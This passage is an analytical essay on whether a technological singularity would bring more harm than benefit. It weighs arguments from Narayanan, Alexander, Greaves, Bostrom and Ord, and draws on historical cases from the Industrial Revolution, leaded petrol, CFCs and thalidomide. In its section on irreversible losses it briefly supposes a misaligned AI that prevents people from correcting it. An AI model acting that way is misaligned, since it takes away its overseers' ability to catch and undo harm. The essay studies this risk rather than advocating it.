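Slow adoption could prevent a lot of suffering. If the first ten hospitals to use a faulty system discover the fault, the next thousand can avoid it. This is a reply to the argument that harms would arrive faster than remedies, because AI would affect most people only as fast as organisations chose to adopt it.

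The reply works best for faults that show up quickly in the places that use the technology. It works less well for a product like the food additive that slowly damages kidneys, because millions of people might be eating it before doctors notice the damage. It doesn't work for deliberate attacks, since a hospital that has never bought an AI product can still lose its records to a hacker who uses one. AI companies can also adopt their own technology much faster than hospitals can, as Anthropic has done in its research, so the loop could run quickly inside a few companies while the rest of the economy was still learning to use older models.

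Narayanan has largely kept to his view. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* criticised readers who had moved towards the thesis because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, arguing that one product release is weak evidence of where AI is heading. In a talk at a leading machine-learning conference in July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity" and said he wasn't worried about AI that improves itself. As quoted by O'Reilly, he doesn't expect even self-improving AI to avoid the usual delays in adoption.

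As evidence for his view, the journalist Derek Thompson notes that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, and that the AI researcher François Chollet says AI can't yet do any job from 2022 from start to finish without supervision. The framework gives reasons to expect AI to keep spreading gradually, but it makes an exception for a discontinuity, and a singularity would be one. If AI spread suddenly instead, people could no longer count on seeing harms early enough to correct them.

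### Evidence that would decide the matter

Amodei's forecasts are the easiest to test. At ten times the present pace, cancer death rates would fall by about 18% a year instead of 2%, and national statistics would clearly show the change within a few years. If AI became as capable as he imagines and death rates were still following their old trend ten years later, his case would be much weaker. Income and health in poor countries would show whether the gains were reaching the people who needed them most.

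To show that AI had brought a net gain, researchers would have to weigh any fall in death rates against the harm AI had done, including harm nobody had predicted. They would have to count unforeseen benefits just as carefully. Nobody who studied bacterial immunity in the 1980s expected it to lead to gene editing, and a list of AI's likely benefits drawn up now would probably miss similar discoveries.

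Bostrom's question is harder to settle because the best time to launch depends on the size of the risk and on how fast safety research reduces it, and nobody has a reliable measure of either. Deutsch's claim has no deadline, so a disease that went uncured for a century wouldn't refute it.

The strongest evidence against Thorstad would be several generations of AI, each taking less time to develop than the last without a matching increase in computing power. If the recent acceleration faded as the easier improvements ran out, that would support him. Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong if AI caused a large new harm without smaller cases appearing first, or if hospitals, courts and governments began to adopt new technology in weeks instead of years. Records of when each harm first appeared, and how many people it affected before there was a remedy, would show whether slow adoption was protecting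 people.

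## Whether not knowing makes harm likelier than benefit

If nobody can foresee the results of a singularity, that is not evidence that they will be good or bad. Anyone who concludes that a singularity will probably be fine or probably be terrible needs a further reason.

Scott Alexander made half of this point in his reply to Cowen, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He uses "safe uncertainty fallacy" to mean concluding that something will go well because we have no idea how it will go. If astronomers spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth, nobody would know what was about to happen, and few people would find that reassuring.

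A defender of Cowen could appeal to a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since they began to farm, and none has killed everyone. Alexander responds that, by his count, early human species gave rise to more intelligent ones about a dozen times, and the newcomer wiped out its predecessor each time. The estimated risk is therefore near 0% or near 100%, depending on whether AI is compared to the inventions or to the species. Choosing between them requires knowing whether AI is more like a tool or a successor, which is what the two sides already disagree about.

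Both base rates are about extinction. Even the one for inventions gives little reassurance about suffering, since it is hard to name a major invention that never hurt anybody.

### Why counting scenarios gives no probabilities

Alexander also considers estimating the starship's danger by counting possibilities, which doesn't work because some are far broader than others. The aliens might want to study people, convert them to a religion, buy some uranium or settle on Venus. If someone lists a hundred such possibilities, only one of which is that the aliens kill everyone, and treats them all as equally likely, the risk appears to be 1%. A more inventive person could list another hundred and halve it, but the danger can't depend on how many stories people have thought of. "They want to study us" covers thousands of possible visits, far more than "they give gingerbread to one civilisation every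 555 galactic years", so the two shouldn't count equally.

A pessimist can make the same mistake in reverse. Suppose she lists 99 ways a singularity could make people miserable and one way it could go well, then concludes that the chance of misery is 99%. Her figure depends on how many outcomes of each kind she could imagine. If disasters are easier to describe than successes, as Cowen believes, her list would probably look like this whatever the real danger was.

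The forum post *Counting arguments in AI safety* applies the same objection to the argument that most possible aims for an AI would be bad for people. It uses Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about a triangle with equal sides whose corners lie on a circle. The puzzle is to find the chance that a line drawn at random across the circle is longer than a side of the triangle.

| How to draw the line | Chance that it is longer |
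|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the line | 1/4 |

All three methods of drawing the line seem fair, so "at random" has no definite meaning until someone says which one to use. "Most possible aims" is similarly undefined until someone says how an AI comes to have an aim.

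One commenter replied that friendly aims would be a tiny share of an AI's possible aims under almost any way of counting them. The post's author answered that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet evolution produces legs again and again. Nobody knows how hard it is to build a training process that favours concern for people as strongly as evolution favours legs. The author accepted that such counts are some evidence but thought they should matter less the less the counting method resembles how engineers actually train AI, which seems right.

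Alexander's own rule for total ignorance, that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, has a similar problem. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, imagines picking a book from a shelf where each cover is a single colour. Ignorance seems to make the chance of red one half if the options are red and not red, but one tenth if the options are ten colours. Similarly, someone might put the chance that a singularity would make many people suffer at 50%. Asked separately about illness, want, fear, grief and loss of freedom, she might give each of them 50%. If the five are independent, the chance of at least one is 97%, though she has learned nothing new.

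Not knowing is no reason to refuse to give odds. Another comment on the post describes a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence spares humanity and costs one cent if it doesn't, offered to someone otherwise unaffected by the result. Almost anyone would take it, so they must have a rough idea of the odds. The post's author conceded this but was reluctant to bet at odds near 50–50. Ignorance may leave a person with a wide range of probabilities instead of a single figure.

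A person can also coherently expect a bad surprise without knowing what it will be, as a lawyer expects loopholes in a long tax law. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who gives each action a chance of producing a result she can't explain and guesses how good or bad that result would be. But not knowing what the result will be is no reason to guess that it would be bad. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) points out that uncertainty favours leaving things alone only if the expected harm is larger than the expected benefit. A pessimist therefore needs some other reason to expect the surprises to do more harm than good.

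### When unknown effects cancel out

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people can hardly ever tell whether an act will do more good than harm, because most of its effects are remote and unpredictable. Greaves gives the example of a man who helps an old lady across the road and delays a few other people by some seconds. One of them conceives a child that day, and the delay changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and its descendants do depends partly on the man's kindness, and one of those descendants might be a murderous dictator.

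Greaves shows that these effects probably won't all cancel out. Suppose an act has 10,000 unknown effects, and each is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of welfare. Many will offset one another, but the total will still typically be about 80 units above or below zero. With a million effects, it will be about 800 units. Either total would be much larger than a foreseeable benefit of one unit.

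The effects do cancel out in the man's expectations. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which leaving her on the kerb does. The unknown effects therefore don't change his estimate of either choice, and he should help her. Greaves calls this "simple" cluelessness. If the unknown effects of a singularity were like this, people could expect them to be very large but would have no reason to expect them to be bad.

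Lenman objects that such reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that people should treat possibilities as equally likely when their evidence doesn't favour any of them. The book example shows that this rule can contradict itself. Greaves replies that the rule needs limits, but that nobody can do without it. People use it when they give a coin an even chance of landing heads, and doctors use a version of it when they interpret medical trials. Few cases for using it are clearer than two stories that are exact mirror images.

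In other cases, the reasons to expect harm and the reasons to expect benefit aren't symmetrical. A charity that gives out bednets saves children from malaria, and some of those children will later have children of their own. If the population grows as a result, there are serious arguments that this would be good and serious arguments that it would be bad. The arguments are of different kinds, so it is unclear how to weigh them, and a person can't simply assume they cancel out and put the chance of harm at 50%. Greaves calls this "complex" cluelessness.

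A singularity is like the bednets case because there are reasoned arguments on both sides, and they are not symmetrical. The hope is that AI would cure diseases, and the fear is that it would pursue the wrong aims. Greaves tentatively suggests that people in this position should hold a set of probabilities instead of one. Suppose someone thinks going ahead would be better on some of these probabilities and waiting would be better on others. A lenient rule, which forbids an option only if another does better on every probability in the set, would allow both. A strict rule, which forbids an option if another does better on any of them, would forbid both, so neither rule helps much with the decision.

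Some philosophers think the problem is worse than Greaves allows. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails. *Clues for Consequentialists* is more hopeful. It argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, even if nobody can trace the effects of a single act. Anyone who wants to argue that unforeseen effects are more likely to be harmful than beneficial needs such a pattern, and there are four plausible candidates.

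### Side effects that nobody chose

A company sells a blood-pressure drug because it lowers blood pressure. Nobody chose the drug for its side effects, which is a reason to expect less benefit from them than from the main effect, but that alone is no reason to expect harm, since an effect that nobody chose could be good or bad.

Choosing among plans makes disappointment more likely than a pleasant surprise, because people tend to choose the plans they have overrated. Suppose a government compares ten projects, each worth $100 million, using unbiased estimates with a standard deviation of $10 million. The project that looks best will seem to be worth about $115 million, so the government will usually get about $15 million less than it expected.

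Real planners do have biases. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, studied 2,062 large projects in 104 countries, mostly infrastructure such as railways and dams. Costs averaged 39% more than planners had forecast, and benefits, measured by how much people used the project in its first year, averaged 10% less. In 78% of the 327 projects with both figures, the bad surprises outweighed the good ones. Cost overruns did not improve significantly over more than eighty years.

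They were testing an optimistic theory by the economist Albert Hirschman, who had studied 11 development projects. Hirschman thought planners underestimate the difficulties ahead but underestimate their own ingenuity even more, so a project that runs into trouble typically turns out as well as they had hoped, or better. This happened with a German light-rail line, which cost 78% more than expected but had 158% more benefit. *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg, 2018), a reply to critics, agrees that such cases exist but denies that they are typical.

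This is the best evidence here that surprises tend to be bad, but it measures how far projects fall short of expectations, not whether they do harm. If planners expect a project to bring $2 of benefit for each dollar of cost, and it has the average overrun and the average shortfall, it still brings roughly $1.30 of benefit per dollar. People are worse off than the planners promised but better off than if nobody had built it. The figures also leave out most effects on outsiders, such as villagers who lose their homes to a dam or firms that grow up along a new railway.

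The tilt is not universal. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein report that studies of United States regulations have found no systematic bias in the forecasts, though the samples were small. Companies sometimes find unexpectedly cheap ways to comply, and the officials who make the forecasts are fairly well insulated from politics. Railway planners, by contrast, compete for money, so they gain by making their projects look good. AI companies also compete for money, which is a reason to discount their promises.

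People also change how they use a technology after its release. If doctors find that the blood-pressure drug relieves migraines, they start to prescribe it for migraines, and if they find that it causes migraines, they prescribe something else. Good side effects therefore become more common and bad ones rarer, but patients suffer the bad ones until doctors discover them. A singularity would make this correction less useful if new products arrived faster than doctors could learn about the old ones.

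### Large changes to something that works

Someone who opens a working watch and moves a part at random will probably make it keep worse time. The British geneticist Ronald Fisher gave this idea a mathematical form in 1930, when he asked why evolution seems to proceed by small steps. He described an organism by n traits, each with a best value, and measured how far the organism was from having all of them right. If that distance is d, and a mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, the chance that it ends up closer to the best point is approximately

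P = 1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, note that the formula holds when n is large. With 25 traits, it gives these chances of improvement:

| Size of change (r) | Starting 1 unit from the best point | Starting 10 units away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 45% |
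| 1 | 0.6% | 40% |

A walker lost on a flat plain shows why the size of a random change matters. If she is one kilometre from home and takes a tiny step in a random direction, she is almost as likely to get closer as to get further away. If she walks more than two kilometres in a straight line, she must end up further away, even if she sets off directly towards home. For distances in between, she gets closer only if enough of her movement is towards home. *The probability of improvement in Fisher's geometric model* (2015) gives the general requirement: the share of the change that points towards the best point must be larger than r/2d, where r is the size of the change and d is the distance to the best point. For a walk of half a kilometre, that share is a quarter. On a plain, about 42% of directions meet the requirement. With 25 traits, each a separate dimension, only about 11% do, because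 there are many more ways to go wrong.

Fisher's model gives pessimists an account of how the changes come about, which counting scenarios did not. Human wellbeing also depends on many conditions, so if a singularity made large, random changes to many of them, most of those changes would make life worse.

Several changes at once can also do harm that none would do alone. Hwang and colleagues describe pairs of helpful mutations that overshoot the best point when they occur together. Suppose an organism is one unit away from the best point, and each of two mutations would move it 1.2 units in the right direction. Either one alone would leave it 0.2 units past that point, but both would leave it 1.4 units past, worse off than at the start. Two drugs might likewise each bring a patient's blood pressure down to a healthy level, but together lower it so far that the patient faints.

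The most obvious reply is that people don't change their lives at random. Doctors try to cure diseases, and engineers try to build bridges that stay up. Even blind changes can improve things if people keep the good ones and discard the rest, as in natural selection. In the middle row of the table, a change made one unit from the best point has an 11% chance of helping. If people could try ten such changes separately and discard the failures, they would have a 67% chance of finding at least one that helped. The model therefore supports the pessimist only where nobody directs the changes, where something directs them towards the wrong aim, or where people can't discard their mistakes in time.

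Another reply is that human life is a long way from the best point. Many people are ill, poor or lonely, and everybody ages. In the right-hand column of the table, even a change of size 1 has a 40% chance of helping. Being far from the best point removes most of the bias toward harm, although the losses from random change still slightly outweigh the gains on average.

### Whether people are already near the best point

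Bostrom and Ord devised a test for people who assume that things are about as good as they can be, and applied it to a medically safe treatment that would raise human intelligence. Many people expect such a treatment to have bad results overall, but most of them would also expect bad results from lowering intelligence. Anyone who expects both must believe that the present level is better than those just above and below it. Very few possible levels could meet that condition, so it would be a strange coincidence if the present one did. Bostrom and Ord conclude that people who hold this belief need to give a reason for it, and that those who can't are probably biased towards the status quo.

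Sometimes there is a good explanation for why something is already close to its best state. Evolution has probably brought the size of the human heart close to the best value for the body. But evolution selects for having descendants, not for happiness, and people no longer live as their distant ancestors did. A taste for sugar helped people survive when food was scarce, but it now makes many people ill. No process has fitted modern societies to human welfare nearly as precisely as evolution fitted the heart to the body.

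The difficulty of adjusting to a change could be another explanation. To test it, Bostrom and Ord imagine that a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and that doctors offset the damage with a permanent treatment. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people are about to become cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. If the gain is worth the adjustment in that case, it is hard to see why it wouldn't have been worth it without the poison.

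The same test challenges anyone who thinks that more technology would make life worse. Few people would want to go back to the medicine of 1925, and it would be a coincidence if technology had reached its ideal level in 2026. But the test works less well for a singularity than for a modest treatment. Bostrom and Ord accept that it is less decisive for very large changes, because the best level is more likely to fall within a wide range than a narrow one. The test also covers only how much technology people have, not how quickly they get it, so someone could want all the technology of 2100 without wanting it to arrive by 2036.

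The intelligence might also belong to somebody else. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe couldn't have foreseen enormous benefits such as music, novels and jokes. This is a good reply to anyone who imagines only unforeseen harms. Yet Alexander's base rate starts with the same *Australopithecus*, which he says died out when a more intelligent species came along. *Australopithecus* would have gained a great deal from becoming more intelligent itself, but gained nothing from sharing the world with a more intelligent species. AI might put people in either position, depending on whether it works for them.

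### Why losses can outweigh equal gains

Even if gains and losses were equally likely and equally large, the losses might matter more, because money has diminishing returns, as food does in the land example. If welfare is the logarithm of income, each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare.

Suppose a man has an even chance of gaining or losing half his income. His average income stays the same, but his average welfare changes by

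½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.5 = ln 0.87

If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare, an even chance of gaining or losing 50% of income is as bad as a certain loss of about 13%. The same is true of a society in which half the people gain 50% and the other half lose 50%. To offset the losers' lost welfare, the winners would have to double their incomes, which would make the whole economy 25% larger. An economy could therefore grow by a fifth while average welfare fell.

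Losses hurt more than equal gains help, but a big enough gain can still make a gamble worthwhile. Under the same formula, an even chance of multiplying income by a hundred or halving it is as good as a certain sevenfold increase. The gamble would be worth taking unless the chance of halving were more than 87%. Someone who expects a singularity to make everyone enormously rich can therefore accept that losses weigh more and still think the gamble is a good one.

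The answer changes again if the loss could be much worse than a halving. By the formula, an even chance of one's income rising a hundredfold or falling to a thousandth of its present level is as bad as a certain loss of 68%. If the income fell, a man who now earns $20,000 a year would have to live on $20. The formula probably understates how much the poorest people would suffer, because it treats every halving of income alike. A farmer on $2 a day may starve if he loses half his income, while a millionaire has to sell a house.

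People can also exaggerate losses. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When psychologists described one programme as certain to save 200 of them, 72% of subjects preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same programme as certain to let 400 die, only 22% preferred it. People may feel that unforeseen harms must outweigh unforeseen benefits partly because they think of the harms as losses and the benefits as gains they would merely go without.

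### Losses that nobody can undo

If people can undo their mistakes, they can make many and still benefit overall. Suppose each new technology is equally likely to make life one unit better or one unit worse per year for 20 years. If nobody can withdraw it, the average effect is zero. If people can recognise a bad technology and withdraw it after two years, a good one adds 20 units and a bad one subtracts only two, so the average gain is nine units. If a remedy takes 13 years, as it did for the food additive that damaged people's kidneys, the average gain is only three and a half.

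In this example, irreversibility takes away the advantage that people normally get from trial and error, but it doesn't make change harmful by itself. Of the four candidates, it seems to be the most important for a singularity, because it weakens the replies to two of the others. People steer technology largely by correcting it, and they can't correct it if a misaligned AI prevents them or if the victims are already dead.

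Permanent losses also become more likely the more often people risk them. An irreversible disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year has a 64% chance of happening within 50 years. A singularity that packed 50 years of such risks into five would leave much less time to reduce them.

But gains can be permanent too. Doctors eradicated smallpox, and nobody has caught it naturally since the 1970s. If a disaster and a lasting remedy for it each had a 2% chance of arriving each year, the disaster would come first only about half the time. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, since some people die before the cures arrive. Irreversibility favours caution most clearly when a delay would be short and a mistake would be permanent.

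### Which parts of the claim survive

These arguments do not affect the first of the claim's four steps, that a singularity would surprise its makers. They also make it very hard to deny that some of the surprises would be harmful. Even if the surprises leaned strongly towards benefit and each had only a 5% chance of doing any harm, the chance of at least one harmful surprise among 100 independent ones would be more than 99%.

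The step from harm to suffering holds for the same reason. If only one harmful surprise in five makes people suffer, the chance that at least one of 100 surprises causes suffering is 63%, and for 1,000 surprises it is almost 100%. A century of new technology would surely bring more than 1,000. This calculation assumes that the surprises are independent. They might not be, because a superintelligence with good aims might screen out the harmful ones all at once, but it would have to catch nearly every one, including those that arrived before it was ready.

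The many unknown effects of a singularity could easily add up to a large net harm or a large net benefit, so very great suffering and very great relief from suffering are both serious possibilities. Some losses would be permanent, which is a further reason to take the possibility of great suffering seriously. Whether the suffering would outweigh the gains depends on who or what steers the changes, towards which aims, and how quickly people can reverse the bad ones. Someone who knows nothing about these things has no grounds for either expecting a net loss or ruling one out.

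## Who was hurt by earlier waves of new technology

The British Industrial Revolution, which ran from roughly the 1760s to the 1830s, is the period of rapid technological change that economists have studied most. It eventually made almost everyone in Britain richer, but for several decades most workers gained little and some became much poorer.

### Slow wages in a growing economy

Friedrich Engels described the misery of English workers in the 1840s, and the economic historian Robert Allen named the period after him. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared growth in output per worker with growth in real wages, meaning what wages could buy.

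| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

At the earlier rate, a man's real wage would have risen by about 8% over a 40-year working life. Meanwhile, profits grew from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than 40% in the mid-nineteenth.

Allen argues that the new inventions could raise output only if someone paid for many machines, factories and houses. Capital was scarce, so its owners earned high returns, and they reinvested part of the money. By about 1850 they had built enough for wages to rise along with output. Rapid population growth delayed this, because each extra worker needed equipment too. When Allen ran his model without population growth, the pause in wage growth disappeared.

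Historians dispute almost all of these figures. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, calculates that output per worker rose by 38% or 39% between 1780 and 1840, not 46%. He also lists estimates of real wage growth over the same years, which range from 12% to 46.5%. Real wages are hard to estimate partly because historians know a labourer's daily pay but not how many days he worked. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal Wages?*, avoided this problem by using the pay of workers hired by the year, and their figures imply a rise of 35%.

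The highest estimate of wage growth comes from the economic historian Gregory Clark. If it is right, wages grew faster than output and workers did better than their employers. Allen thinks Clark's price index is less reliable than the alternatives, and points out that even Clark's series shows a period when wages did not grow.

Crafts accepts that living standards rose slowly but denies that employers took a growing share at their workers' expense. By his figures, labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, and profits grew at the expense of landlords. Workers could keep their share and still struggle because the goods they made fell in price faster than the goods they bought. Cotton cloth, for instance, became much cheaper, but clothing was a small part of a family's spending.

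Crafts regards the small rise in wages as a good result because the population was growing so fast. He estimates that if population growth had affected real wages as it did in earlier centuries, they would have fallen by about a quarter by 1820. That is a fair defence of the new technology, but it would have been little comfort to a family at the time. In *Pessimism Perpetuated*, Feinstein allowed for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of town life, and found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

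### The handloom weavers

None of these estimates shows average wages falling over the whole period, but some groups did much worse than the average. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes one of the largest of these groups, the handloom weavers who made cotton cloth at home.

Machines helped weavers at first. From the 1770s, spinning machines made yarn cheap and plentiful, which created so much work for weavers that many former spinners took up weaving. Between about 1780 and 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. Average weekly earnings then fell from 20 shillings in 1806 to just over 8 in 1820, and real wages more than halved. A week's earnings would buy 281 pounds of food around 1800, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, but only 103 pounds around 1820. By the 1830s, many weavers were working 14 to 16 hours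 a day, six days a week.

Overcrowding in the trade probably drove down handloom weavers' pay before most of the power looms, which wove cloth in factories, arrived. Weaving was easy to learn, and about 56,000 more people took it up between 1806 and 1820. Power looms usually get the blame, but Britain had only about 2,400 of them in 1813 and 14,000 in 1820, compared with some 240,000 handloom weavers. They can't explain the whole fall in pay, though they later ensured that it never recovered.

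Most weavers stayed in the trade anyway. Factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, and their owners preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. Many weavers also hated the idea of factory work. The historian E. P. Thompson described how a weaving family had worked together at home, talking or singing over the looms and sitting down to meals when they chose. In a factory they would have had to keep the owner's hours. Some weavers accepted near-starvation to avoid this loss of freedom, which wage figures don't measure.

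In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Experience with spinning machines supported this view, since people who lost work in spinning had soon found it in weaving. Ricardo assumed that the next wave of machines would affect workers much as the last one had. By 1821 he had changed his mind, probably because he had seen how poor the weavers had become. The weavers had seen the danger sooner, and had been protesting and petitioning Parliament for years.

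### How long the losses lasted

Real wages across the economy probably began to rise steadily in the 1830s, but pay in the cotton factories barely improved until about 1850. A weaver who was 20 when his wages began to fall in 1806 would have been 64 in 1850.

Acemoglu and Johnson give two reasons why workers eventually shared in the gains. The first is that later technology also created new kinds of work. Before about 1850, new machines mostly took over work that people already did, but railways and heavy industry needed people to design and maintain equipment and keep records. The second is that workers gained power. Before 1832, fewer than 10% of British men could vote, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together for higher pay. As more men got the vote and trade unions grew stronger, workers could demand a larger share of what they produced.

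In Allen's model, by contrast, wages recovered once investment caught up with the new technology, and no reform was needed. Acemoglu and Johnson think workers could have stayed poor if employers had made different choices about technology or if Parliament had refused to share power. Allen's model reproduces the main course of wages up to 1860 without including politics, which counts in its favour. But investment, new jobs and political reform all increased at around the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects using one country's history.

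### Health in the industrial towns

People's health suffered most in the large towns. *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport, 2020) estimates that life expectancy at birth between 1838 and 1844 was 27 years in Liverpool and 28 in Manchester. These averages are low mainly because so many children died. Davenport's figures imply that about 44% of children born in Manchester died before age five, compared with about 17% in a mostly rural part of Devon.

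It is harder to say how many of these deaths industrialisation caused. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney argued that life expectancy fell sharply in fast-growing industrial towns in the 1830s and 1840s. Szreter blamed local politicians who refused to spend money on housing, sanitation and vaccination. Davenport found that deaths of young children had also risen in rural Devon and in Stockholm, which was hardly growing. She thinks a more dangerous strain of scarlet fever was an important cause. Szreter and Mooney contested her findings, and she defended them in *Nineteenth-century mortality trends* (Davenport, 2021).

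The evidence from places without factories strongly supports Davenport. Towns had also been deadly long before the factories came. In the mid-eighteenth century, about a third of London's babies died before their first birthday. But industrialisation could cause more deaths even if no town became more dangerous, because it drew families from the countryside into places where their children were much more likely to die.

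Height is another measure of health, since children who are often hungry or ill tend to grow into shorter adults. *Optimists or pessimists?* (Cinnirella, 2008) concluded from height records that nutrition in Britain worsened substantially between 1740 and 1865. But much of the evidence on height comes from soldiers, and Britain's soldiers were volunteers. *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle* (Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz, 2017) argues that when civilian jobs improve, taller and more productive men stop joining the army, so the average soldier gets shorter even if the average man does not.

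Bodenhorn and colleagues support this by comparing countries. Heights appear to have fallen during industrialisation in Britain, the United States, Sweden and the Habsburg empire, whose armies all relied on volunteers. They found no large and lasting fall in countries such as France, Italy and the Netherlands, where the army measured nearly every young man. So a decline in soldiers' heights might mean that children were hungrier or that civilians were better paid. The death rates are much stronger evidence that people suffered.

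Lasting improvement in life expectancy began only in the 1870s, and Manchester was slow to benefit. In the 1890s about 35% of children there still died before the age of five. Fewer than 1% of British children now die that young, and life expectancy has roughly doubled since the 1840s, to about 81. Most of these gains went to people born in the twentieth century, and the people who had borne the early losses did not live to see them.

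### Leaded petrol, CFCs and thalidomide

Industrialisation involved thousands of inventions, so it is hard to say which of them hurt whom. The harm from single products is easier to trace. Leaded petrol, the gases known as CFCs and the drug thalidomide all did harm that surprised most of the people who used them.

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Thalidomide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1923 | About 1930 | 1957 |
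| First warning | Early 1920s | 1974 | About 1959 for nerve damage, 1961 for birth defects |
| Proof | 1970s, for harm to children's minds | 1985–87 | 1961–62 |
| Remedy | US ban for road vehicles in 1996, last country in 2021 | Treaty in 1987, production in rich countries mostly ended by 1996 | Off sale in most countries by 1962 |
| People harmed | Hundreds of millions exposed as children | Unknown number with skin cancer or cataracts | More than 10,000 babies |

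General Motors began selling petrol with added lead because it made engines run more smoothly. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and some objected from the start. In 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey, some after violent hallucinations. At a government conference the next year, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before anyone noticed. A government committee then examined drivers and garage workers, found no grounds for a ban and recommended more research. The industry paid for most of that research over the next 40 years.

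In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests, even if they had no obvious symptoms. The sociologist Michael McFarland and his colleagues later estimated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had worrying levels of lead in their blood as young children, mostly from leaded petrol.

The makers of leaded petrol knew that lead was poisonous, and eminent scientists had told them that exhaust fumes might be dangerous, so it is misleading to call the harm unforeseen. But nobody in 1925 could have known that it would take the form of a slight loss of intelligence across much of a generation. In Merton's terms, the mistake was due partly to ignorance and partly to immediacy of interest, because the companies had a profitable product and little wish to look for reasons to stop selling it.

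CFCs are a much better example of unforeseen harm. The same General Motors chemist, Thomas Midgley, helped to develop them as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases in early refrigerators, which sometimes leaked and killed people at home. CFCs didn't burn and were safe to breathe in ordinary use. In 1930 nobody knew that they could drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone, the gas that shields people from ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, when CFCs had been in use for more than 40 years.

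Molina and Rowland had predicted only a gradual thinning of the ozone layer. But in 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The loss was caused by reactions on ice clouds that the early models had left out. Governments agreed on a treaty two years later, in time to prevent most of the skin cancers that scientists feared.

The German company Grünenthal sold thalidomide as an unusually safe sedative, and many women took it for morning sickness. By 1960 doctors were reporting that it damaged patients' nerves. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to a wave of babies born with severely shortened or missing limbs, and the company withdrew it within days. About 40% of the affected babies died at birth or soon after.

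Nobody is known to have warned that thalidomide could cause birth defects before it went on sale. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application to sell it in the United States, was worried by reports of nerve damage and asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy. The company had none, so she withheld approval, which kept the drug off the US market. Kelsey didn't foresee missing limbs, but she wouldn't assume the drug was safe without evidence. More testing might not have settled the matter, because rats are largely immune to the effect, although it later appeared in rabbits.

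The delays differ so much partly because some harms were easier to see than others. Lenz could link thalidomide to limb defects within about four years because such defects had been very rare. Lead's harm was harder to notice because a child who lost a few IQ points looked like any other child.

### How often warnings are wrong

The most thorough collection of such cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first of its two volumes, published in 2001, contains 14 case studies, including asbestos, mad cow disease and the family of chemicals that includes CFCs. The agency asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators did about it. The volume concludes that no one could have foreseen some of the harm, but that in many other cases people ignored clear warnings.

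The second volume, which the European Environment Agency published in 2013, adds leaded petrol, the pesticide DDT, tobacco smoke and others. The agency judged that in its nine historical cases of ignored health hazards, there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier. If those cases are typical, much of the harm from new technology surprises people only because nobody acted on what a few experts already knew.

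Warnings can also be wrong, and acting on them can deprive people of something useful. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) identifies 88 cases, from the literature and interviews with experts, in which governments had supposedly regulated a harmless product. Most did not qualify, because the risk was real, scientists were still unsure or nobody had regulated the product. Cambridge Network reports that only four were genuine false alarms: the United States' response to swine flu in 1976 and restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and corn thought to be at risk from a leaf disease.

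The study's 88 cases were examples that critics of regulation had complained about, not a sample of all warnings, so it doesn't show that 95% of warnings are right. It also counted a false alarm only if a government had acted on it. If 500 scientists had each warned about a different harmless product and governments had ignored them all, the study would still have counted four false alarms. The study shows that critics have exaggerated how often governments overreact, but officials can't use it to estimate how likely the next warning is to be true.

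### What lists of disasters leave out

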